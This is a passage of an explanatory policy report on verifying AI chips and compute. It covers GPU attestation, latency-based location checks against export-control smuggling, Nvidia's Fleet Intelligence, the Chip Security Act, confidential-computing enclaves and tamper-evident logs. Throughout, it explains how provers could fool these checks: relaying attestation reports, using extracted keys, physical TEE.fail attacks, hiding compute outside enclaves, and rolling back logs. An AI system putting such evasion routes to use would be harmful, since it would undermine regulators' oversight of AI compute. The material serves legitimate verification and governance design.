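When software on the host passes a challenge to the GPU, the GPU returns a signed report containing that challenge and a list of measurements of its firmware and settings. The checker traces the GPU's certificate back to Nvidia, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked it, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's published reference values for each firmware and driver version. An operator can run these checks with a local tool or send the report to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a signed result. If the operator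 uses the service, Nvidia is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier, as RFC 9334 defines those roles.

A valid report shows that a genuine GPU with a particular identity is using approved firmware. It doesn't list the models the GPU has trained or run, and it doesn't cover the host. To check the whole server, a regulator needs a second report from the TPM or CPU, and reason to believe that both reports came from the same machine. Encrypted sessions between the CPU and GPU, a feature of secure enclaves, can link the two reports.

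### A genuine device in the wrong place

An operator can exploit the missing link with a relay. Suppose server A runs forbidden software and server B runs approved software. When A receives a challenge, it forwards the challenge to B, where a genuine TPM signs an accurate report about B. A then returns this report as its own. The challenge is fresh, the certificate is valid and the hashes match the reference values, but the report describes B instead of A.

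An inspector can make this harder by visiting once, connecting directly to each server and recording its public key. B's signature would then no longer pass for A's. The operator could still unsolder A's discrete TPM and install it in a clean machine, which is one reason to put seals on the board as well.

Location is the central issue for American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the typical smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports GPUs legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to about 10,000. Ansari points out that the controls assume officials can verify who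 uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so.

Satellite positioning is a poor solution, because GPS signals are too weak to reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. Internet addresses are not much better. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which need a licence for export to China, through monitoring pages with apparently Chinese addresses. According to *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), Lava warned that a proxy could have routed the traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. A smuggler could also use a proxy to make a GPU in China appear to be in Malaysia.

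### What the reply time can prove

The most widely discussed location check relies on the speed of light, which limits how fast a signal can travel even when a proxy hides the chip's address. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends a fresh challenge to the chip and measures how long a signed reply takes to come back.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. In general,

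maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

The chip is usually much closer than its response time suggests, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. An operator can add delay and fail the check, but can't use delay to make a distant chip look close. Since delays only add time, a landmark can send many challenges and use the fastest valid reply.

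A cautious verifier should allow for links faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and some financial traders already use microwave links for their speed. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply only places the chip within 1,500 km.

Even the looser limit is enough for a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km away, so a reply to a landmark in the city within 10 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and mainland China. Hanoi is much harder because the Chinese border is less than 150 km away. A landmark there would need a reply in about 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign. If the chip's firmware supports it, a protocol can leave signing out of the timed part. The chip first returns a short value that only it could have, then signs a record of the exchange.

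IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which proposed the method for export controls in 2024, describes it as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for enforcement and difficult to fake. Some advocates seem to expect more precision. The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, describes confirming that a chip "remains within a 50-mile radius" as a reasonable security measure. Confirming a 50-mile (about 80 km) radius requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds at fibre speed, which seems out of reach for most chips unless there is a landmark in or very near the data centre.

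Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance of every one, but each landmark adds to the cost. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that a full system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had earlier put the cost of setting up and running a software-only scheme for several years at under $1 million. That would pay for about 13 such servers for three years, so the estimates probably assume systems of very different sizes. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks, which could lower the cost. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the trade that the checks are meant to stop. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a case in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through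 an Indian pharmaceutical company.

### Copied keys and silent chips

The timing limit constrains the location of whatever device holds the private key. If someone extracts the key from a GPU, they can leave a copy on a cheap computer in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China. The computer's replies will be fast and correctly signed. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. The method would also have to withstand an operator who deliberately imitates another GPU's fingerprint, which is harder than telling apart GPUs that nobody has tried to disguise.

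Location checks are another reason to put the key inside the accelerator. A check based on the server's discrete TPM would locate only a small chip, which a smuggler can unsolder and leave behind. If every GPU has its own key, a smuggler who moves 100 out of 1,000 has to extract 100 keys to pass the check, because the remaining 900 GPUs cannot sign for the missing ones.

A smuggler who cannot extract the keys can disconnect the GPUs. The verifier then receives no reply, which could equally mean that a GPU has failed, is in storage or has lost its network connection. If 5 per cent of GPUs failed each year (an invented figure), about 96 in a fleet of 100,000 would stop replying every week, and 50 stolen ones would not stand out. The operator might therefore have to return failed GPUs to the manufacturer or show them to an inspector. The verifier also needs to know which GPUs should be replying,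 so IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central register of chips.

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared the costs and benefits of timing checks and physical inspections. It found timing checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. This makes sense because the two methods have different weaknesses. Inspectors can discover that a GPU is missing even if someone is using a copy of its key to answer timing checks, but they cannot visit every data centre each week.

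### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest known deployment in this area is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in December 2025. Before the launch, TRT World reported that the service would estimate a GPU's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the service became generally available for free in May 2026.

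The customer installs an open-source agent program on its servers. The agent collects data from the GPUs without changing their settings and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the last two. Because the customer controls the host that the agent runs on, a dishonest customer could modify the agent to report that a Hopper GPU is still present after it has left the building. For the newer generations, the customer would also need a valid signature from the missing GPU.

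Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool for managing data centres. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia now required Southeast Asian cloud providers to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

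On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use the service, so that they could show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. Nvidia says the service currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery.

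The announcement left out much of what a verifier would need to know. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to take effect and didn't explain how the audits would establish location. Nvidia also hadn't disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that many customers can run the software, but it isn't evidence that the software has caught anyone. The companies in Grunewald's account, which exist only to re-export chips, are the least likely to install it.

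Location checks also can't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and every check will correctly place the GPUs in Malaysia. The Commerce Department introduced rules on such remote access in November 2026, and enforcing them requires evidence about customers, which a timing check cannot provide.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House of Representatives. According to a Reuters explainer in The Standard, chipmakers would have to track the location of their advanced AI processors and alert the government to any suspected diversion to prohibited users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. It would also direct the Commerce Department to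 study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The bill does not require timing checks. Infobae (2026), relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that companies could also comply through site inspections or sworn statements. These options give very different levels of assurance. A sworn statement adds a legal penalty for lying but gives no independent evidence of where the chip is. The bill provides only for finding chips, not for disabling them. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors in the House, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they could connect.

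By November 2026, the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, agreed to its inclusion in the final version, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the bill as of 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

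The Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2026), to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. The objection about feasibility now looks weaker. James Petrie, then a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence also suggests that it considers some form of location reporting practical. The objection that the mechanisms are untested is fairer, because the public evidence consists of demonstrations and a coverage figure,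 with no published trial in which skilled attackers tried to hide a GPU.

The 2025 text's deadline of 180 days after enactment might also be a problem, because major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. A firmware update could be much faster, and IAPS thought six months might be enough.

The trust objection is harder to dismiss. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors that give the United States access to Chinese systems. Nvidia said its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. A timing check requires neither, because the chip only has to sign a random number while the landmark measures how long the response takes. But a customer cannot confirm from the outside that closed firmware does nothing else, and the company that writes it is subject to American law.

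Monitoring software can also create risks. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power and utilisation, which could reveal when a customer is training a model. Lava found the 32 B300s because operators had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, exposing GPU models and unique identifiers. Lava also found that an outsider could crash the tool, a flaw Nvidia has since fixed. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that chip tracking would do more harm than good. The Lava case partly supports this view, but it involved a general monitoring tool, and a scheme limited to signed challenges and reply times would collect far less data.

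Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would have to accept signatures from chips that the other side's companies may have designed, certified and updated. China would rely on Nvidia's certificates to check American data centres, and would have to trust Nvidia not to use its firmware to spy on Chinese ones.

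## Secure enclaves on commercial processors and AI accelerators

On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy a model's weights out of a running program's memory or change the program's instructions. The TPM's registers will stay the same in either case, because they only record what started. A secure enclave, which researchers also call a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated environment that should prevent both the copying and the changes. Vendors sell the technology as confidential computing.

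### What an enclave isolates, and from whom

Cloud firms usually divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and can normally read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, both features of current server processors, can turn a virtual machine into an enclave. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to alter that memory. The processor also signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine started with, so that someone elsewhere can check it.

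The isolation protects the enclave from the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the cloud firm's administrators and other customers on the same server. It doesn't protect anyone from the software inside the enclave. If an approved program writes every question to an unencrypted log, the operator can read it. The operator can also switch the machine off, or watch how much data goes in and out and when. Everyone also has to trust the company that designed the processor.

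Suppose a developer rents a server to run a model whose weights it wants to keep secret. Disk encryption protects the weights if someone steals the drive, and network encryption protects them on the way to the server. But the server must decrypt them to use them, and an administrator can then copy them from memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call this the problem of data in use, as opposed to data at rest or in motion. An enclave keeps the weights unreadable to the administrator during the computation too.

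A customer who suspects that the model was swapped mostly wants to know that nobody changed the program after it started. An enclave helps with this, but its signed measurement covers only the software present at launch, and the weights are usually loaded later. The measured program therefore has to hash the weights and refuse any that don't match the approved hash. A report on the program then also identifies the model, at least to someone who has read the program. Code inside the enclave also has to produce any other claim, such as the number of operations in a training run.

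### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital sends a question about a patient to a medical model. The hospital wants to keep the question private, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights private. The model runs on a rented server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, both in confidential mode.

The cloud firm first starts the virtual machine, which contains software but no secrets yet. The virtual machine generates a new key pair. It then collects two signed reports, one from the CPU covering the virtual machine's software and new public key, and one from the GPU. The developer's key server checks both reports by remote attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

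If the reports pass, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. It encrypts that key with the virtual machine's public key, so the cloud firm can deliver the key but can't read it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.

The hospital's software also checks the reports, then encrypts the question with the public key they contain. Only the attested virtual machine can decrypt the question, whereas in most online services a front-end server decrypts the request and passes it on. If a provider tried to save money by forwarding the encrypted question to a server with a smaller model, that server couldn't decrypt it.

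The virtual machine decrypts the question and prepares it for the model. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The virtual machine encrypts the question with a session key it shares with the GPU and puts the result in the buffer. Anyone who controls the host can read the buffer but will find only encrypted data. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it inside its own protected memory and computes the answer. The answer returns through the buffer to the virtual machine, which encrypts it for the hospital.

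| Place | Form of the question |
|---|---|
| Network and front-end servers | Encrypted for the virtual machine |
| Inside the CPU chip | Plaintext |
| The virtual machine's share of main memory | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Bounce buffer | Encrypted for the GPU |
| Inside the GPU, including its high-bandwidth memory | Plaintext, with outside access blocked |
| Links between GPUs | Encrypted or plaintext, depending on the generation |

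On Nvidia's Hopper generation at least, the GPU's high-bandwidth memory holds data unencrypted. Circuits that refuse outside requests protect the data, as does the difficulty of reaching memory inside the same package as the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the GPU decrypting data on its way into this protected memory, but Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted there as well.

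TDISP, a newer standard, lets a GPU join the virtual machine's enclave directly. The hardware then encrypts the link between the CPU and the GPU, so they no longer need a bounce buffer. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested didn't yet have the hardware and driver support for it.

### From one GPU to a rack

Early accounts of confidential AI describe a single GPU, which for a while was nearly all customers could get. On Hopper servers, the full confidential mode covers one H100 or H200. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight of these GPUs. It places all eight GPUs and their four switches inside one confidential virtual machine, but leaves NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. Someone who could tap those links could read the data on them.

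The Blackwell generation has circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic, but software support came later. NVIDIA's August release notes (2025) still listed confidential mode on the B200 for one GPU only. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum titled *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed that a later driver let eight B200s work together. By 2026, NVIDIA was describing confidential mode with encrypted NVLink on up to eight B200s or B300s.

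For confidential computing with containers, a common way of packaging software, NVIDIA requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. A cloud firm therefore can't rent four confidential GPUs on an eight-GPU server to one customer and use the other four for something else.

Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the enclave to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink. On 27 October 2026, Nvidia and Oracle announced that customers could rent these racks on Oracle's cloud, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). The racks' availability doesn't guarantee that every customer can use them in confidential mode or that the mode performs as promised.

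Frontier training runs use thousands of accelerators, many more than fit in a rack. When accelerators in different servers exchange data, the network card normally reads GPU memory directly. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks this direct access, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and from there to the other GPU, with encryption along the way. They didn't measure how much this slows a multi-server job. For large training runs, the slowdown could easily matter more than any of the published figures.

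There is less public evidence about other companies' accelerators. AMD's SEV-SNP processors can serve as the CPUs in an Nvidia system, but independent tests of a confidential mode on AMD's own accelerators are hard to find. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves isolate software on the CPU. Google rents out confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs and uses enclaves with its own TPUs in a consumer service.

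### The cost in speed

Researchers usually measure the performance overhead of confidential mode by running the same workload with the mode off and then on. Asad and Grunseid did this on a server with eight B200s, using the same disks and GPUs each time. NVIDIA tested Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on B300s. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at the Mozilla subsidiary Anonym, rented a single H100 from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) also used H100s.

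| Test | Workload | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik, H100 | Inference | 4 to 8 per cent fewer words per second |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Inference, two models | 15 and 17 per cent fewer |
| NVIDIA, B300 | Inference, 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0 to 7.5 per cent fewer |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Inference, 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | About 3 per cent fewer |
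| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Inference, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34 to 39 per cent fewer |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training, three set-ups | Each step 11, 13 or 24 per cent longer |

The inference tests count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, which are higher than the figures in the table because they divide the difference by the slower speed, while the table and the other tests divide by the normal speed. Wang and colleagues also found that the first token arrived 22 to 28 per cent later, and that the larger of their two models reached its maximum load with fewer simultaneous requests.

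Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Most of the delay arises when the CPU sends the GPU instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to start a piece of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In one test, the software sent about 185 such instructions for every step of text generation. The extra 12 microseconds per instruction add about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, which is close to the slowdown measured in the test. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown from 141 to 4 per cent.

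Standard software also loses time by waiting for each new token to come back through the bounce buffer. A patch lets the GPU continue working in the meantime. With the patch and the recorded instructions, the slowdown on a single GPU was mostly within measurement noise, although Asad and Grunseid showed this with a different model from the one that had lost up to 39 per cent. Unpatched software may partly explain the figures Wang and colleagues reported, but they didn't trace where the time went. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same bottleneck between CPU and GPU on an H200 as earlier work had found on the H100. The slowdown was largest for short inputs and small batches, where the GPU has little computation to do between transfers.

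Encrypting the links between GPUs reduced their bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent in the Blackwell tests, and software can't remove this overhead. The effect on a user depends on the request, because GPUs exchange a lot of data when a model reads a prompt and much less for each token of the answer. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the overhead of confidential mode was 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 per cent for answers of 2,048.

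Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which describes the better cases in its own results. The average loss was about 5 per cent for short prompts and 3 per cent for long ones. Nvidia sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so neither is a neutral source. But Asad and Grunseid also published the settings that cut speed by more than a third, and anyone with the same hardware can check those results.

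For inference, a careful operator might face an overhead of about 3 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would accept under regulation. Training has a higher overhead. At 13 per cent, a 90-day run would take about 102 days. At 24 per cent, the figure for training with 8-bit numbers, which normally saves time, the run would take about 112 days. A developer with a large cluster would have to buy a lot of extra hardware to make up for that delay. These tests used only one server.

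### Services in use

Anyone can rent a confidential virtual machine with a GPU and check its reports. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud and eight other cloud providers among those adopting Nvidia's technology. But a confidential instance can still have weak settings, so a customer has to examine the attestation report rather than rely on the product's name. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their tests with Secure Boot switched off, so they made no claim about the security of their set-up.

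Someone who uses a finished AI service has fewer options. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the software of every production version in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running software in that log. Outside researchers can run the published software on a Mac, read the source code of some security-critical parts, and earn up to $1 million for finding flaws.

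Users can't check the hardware as easily. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and owns the servers, so users have to trust Apple not to certify a fake chip. As safeguards, Apple takes detailed images of the components before a server is sealed, and an outside observer monitors the checks that follow. An independent company also relays requests and hides users' addresses, so that an attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a particular person's questions to it. These measures go beyond what an ordinary cloud enclave provides, but they still depend on procedures that users cannot witness.

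Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs inside enclaves. At launch, the main outside evidence was a review that Google had commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. The reviewers found some flaws, including one that might have revealed users' identities under certain conditions. They concluded that Google had done a good job of limiting access to user data unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it, so their assurance doesn't extend to cases where the provider itself is suspected of cheating.

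Most developers who build on large models use a general API rather than either service. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation for four of the largest, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (Vertex AI) and Amazon (Bedrock). None of them let a customer check that an answer came from an enclave. Google and Amazon both sell enclave technology to customers who want to run their own software, but hadn't connected it to their model APIs. The documents date from May 2026, so a provider may have added the feature since. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure, which sells an auditable service.

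Ansari blames the providers' product decisions and considers the technology ready for production. He estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. The speed tests mostly support him, since a 3 per cent loss is small for inference. However, providers would also have to let outsiders see enough of their serving software to interpret the enclaves' measurements of it.

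### What the vendors exclude

The CPU makers designed these enclaves for customers who rent a machine in somebody else's building and worry about hackers, other tenants or a dishonest administrator working remotely. The makers don't promise protection from an owner who opens the machine. Encrypted memory defeats some simple physical attacks, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the link encryption used with TDISP guards against physical attacks on the connection. But Intel and AMD both treat determined physical tampering with a running server as outside the scope of TDX and SEV-SNP.

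In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix, including Jalen Chuang, Christina Garman and Daniel Genkin, showed how much that exclusion matters with an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recovered the keys that current, fully updated Intel servers use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign a report describing a secure TDX enclave that doesn't exist, and the report will pass the normal checks. The team also extracted secret keys from software protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The attack undermined Nvidia's confidential mode without breaking the GPU's own keys, because the GPU relies on the enclave on the CPU.

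Researchers at the same universities had published a comparable result on older Intel servers a few weeks earlier. Around the same time, Jesse De Meulemeester of KU Leuven and colleagues used about $50 of equipment to defeat the protections of both Intel's and AMD's enclaves on older servers.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to prevent attacks requiring physical access, and AMD said it didn't plan to release a fix. This matches what the companies had promised, and the protection may be enough for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud firm, which has guards and cameras and little reason to attack its own customers. But when the prover owns the server, the party making the claim has the physical access needed for these attacks.

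Intel can revoke a stolen key, and the key can then be replaced, but only if somebody knows about the theft. The verifier can't detect it from a forged report, which looks the same as a genuine one. If the verifier accepts reports from any genuine processor, the attacker can buy one server, take as long as necessary to extract its key, and use that key to forge reports for machines that have no working enclave. If the verifier accepts only keys that an inspector has registered, the attacker has to open a machine that holds one of those keys and risk discovery.

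### Which claims an enclave can support

An enclave is probably enough for a customer who wants to know which model answered, because it prevents the provider from secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. Unlike the statistical test in *API-TAIL*, it also works when the weights are secret, but the customer then needs someone trustworthy to confirm which model the hash belongs to.

The physical attacks weaken this evidence, because a provider that saves $1 million a year by swapping models can afford $1,000 worth of equipment. It would also need staff to carry out the attack and keep quiet, and it would lose customers if they talked. The evidence is stronger when the provider rents its servers, because the provider then has no physical access and the cloud firm has no obvious motive to help. For now, the larger obstacle is that most API providers don't offer attestation reports.

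An enclave can give a regulator partial evidence about training compute. A measured training program could count its operations and sign the total without revealing the code or data to the regulator. Someone would have to review the counting code, and the developer would have to accept slower training. Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing enclave-based records of how a model was trained.

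The bigger difficulty is that a signed total covers only the run that produced it. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations from an enclave and performs another 4 × 10²⁴ on the same model in ordinary mode, the report is accurate but misleading, because the true total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold. Cloud billing records could reveal the unreported operations, but not if the developer owns its hardware. In that case, the developer's staff would also have the physical access that the vendors exclude from their threat models.

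An enclave on today's chips isn't enough between rival states, because the prover holds the machines and published research has shown that attack equipment is cheap. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI inference, including enclaves, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. Baker and colleagues still see a role for security features inside the chip, which could give the most detailed view of what the chip does. But they consider untrusted suppliers a severe problem, and want chipmakers to build openly published, heavily vetted enclave designs into leading accelerators.

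Confidential mode can interfere with other monitoring. Petrie and Aarne note that it currently blocks outside devices from reading a GPU's memory directly, which is one way an attached guarantee processor could see the workload. Nvidia would have to change this before a verifier could use both confidential mode and direct memory reads on the same accelerator.

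## Tamper-evident logs

An enclave's signed report describes the program it runs, but a verifier may want to know what a whole data centre did over three months. The operator can log this activity but can also edit the log. If the log is tamper-evident, the operator can't alter it without creating a mismatch that an auditor can find.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a design for a log whose keeper is not trusted. Clients send events to the keeper, who adds each one to the log and publishes a signed value that depends on everything logged so far. Auditors can then demand proof that an event is still in the log, or that a later version of the log only adds to an earlier one, but tampering will go undetected if nobody performs these audits.

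Hashes and signatures can show a verifier that nobody has altered a log's entries, and independent witnesses can help ensure that everyone sees the same log. The verifier also wants to know that the log leaves nothing out. This requires someone other than the operator to control the point where an event becomes an entry, because no calculation on a log can reveal an event that never reached it.

### A chain of three entries

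The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, which follows the same rule as the registers in a TPM. Each new value is the hash of the previous value joined to the new entry. A developer's log of training runs might begin like this:

| Entry | Content | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 17 started on 512 chips | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Run 17 stopped after nine days | h₂ = H(h₁ joined to entry 2) |
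| 3 | Run 18 started on 64 chips | h₃ = H(h₂ joined to entry 3) |

If the developer later changes nine days to five, h₂ and h₃ both change. A verifier who already holds the original h₃, which is only 32 bytes, will notice this when they recompute the chain. Without the original h₃, they can't detect the change, because the developer can recalculate the later values to make the chain consistent. The developer can also delete entry 3, since h₂ is a valid end to a shorter log. The developer therefore has to send the latest value to somebody else regularly. Sending one every ten minutes with a 64-byte signature would add up to about 5 MB a year.

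Long chains require a lot of data to check. To prove that an early entry is in the chain, the developer has to supply data for every later entry so that the verifier can recompute the final value. With a billion entries and 32 bytes for each, this could take 32 GB.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

A Merkle tree makes the proofs much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the operator hashes each one, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair to get four values. Repeating this step gives two values and then one, called the root, which depends on all eight entries.

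An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3 in an eight-entry log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, a proof for one entry among a billion needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 960 bytes.

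A consistency proof shows that the operator has only appended entries to a log. Suppose the verifier received the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The old root is the hash covering entries 1 to 4, which forms the left half of the new tree. The operator supplies the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and the verifier checks that hashing the old root with it produces the new root. If the operator has altered any of the first four entries, they cannot feasibly find a hash that passes this check. Other sizes take a few more hashes. When a log grows from three entries to seven, the proof contains the hash covering entries 1 and 2, the hashes of entries 3 and 4, and the hash covering entries 5 to 7. The verifier can rebuild the old root from the hash covering entries 1 and 2 and the hash of entry 3, and the new root from all four hashes.

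Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on a log of 80 million events. Its proof that a given event was in the log took 3 KB, while they estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB. On one processor core, the prototype added 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. It could also delete old events and prove that it had removed only those everyone had agreed to delete.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees for public logs of website certificates, which tell a browser which public key belongs to which site. Without public logs, if a certificate authority mistakenly gave a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the bank might never find out. With them, the bank can watch for certificates in its name. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a revised protocol and formally replaces RFC 6962. A log issues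 a signed timestamp for each certificate, and anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. Under the RFC, failure to supply the proof is evidence that the log is not operating correctly.

### An operator who restores an old backup

Suppose an operator backs up a log at entry 900, and the next 100 entries include records of a forbidden training run. The operator restores the backup and writes 100 harmless entries instead. If the verifier received a root at entry 1,000, the operator can't produce a consistency proof between that root and the new log. But if the verifier last received a root at entry 900, the new log passes every check.

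Hardware can close this gap with a counter that only goes up. A security chip attaches the counter's value to each entry and signs both with a private key that never leaves the chip. After the restore, the log ends at entry 900, but the chip gives the next entry the number 1,001. TPMs already offer such counters. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar protection for firmware, in which a device refuses any version whose number is not higher than the one in its secure memory.

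The counter is useless if the operator can extract the key, because a second machine could then sign replacements for entries 901 to 1,000. The TEE.fail attack on Intel's attestation keys makes this a realistic concern. A gap in the numbers isn't proof of cheating, since an honest operator who restores a backup after a disk failure will have the same gap. An agreement could require copies of the log in several places, so that losing all of them would be hard to blame on a disk failure.

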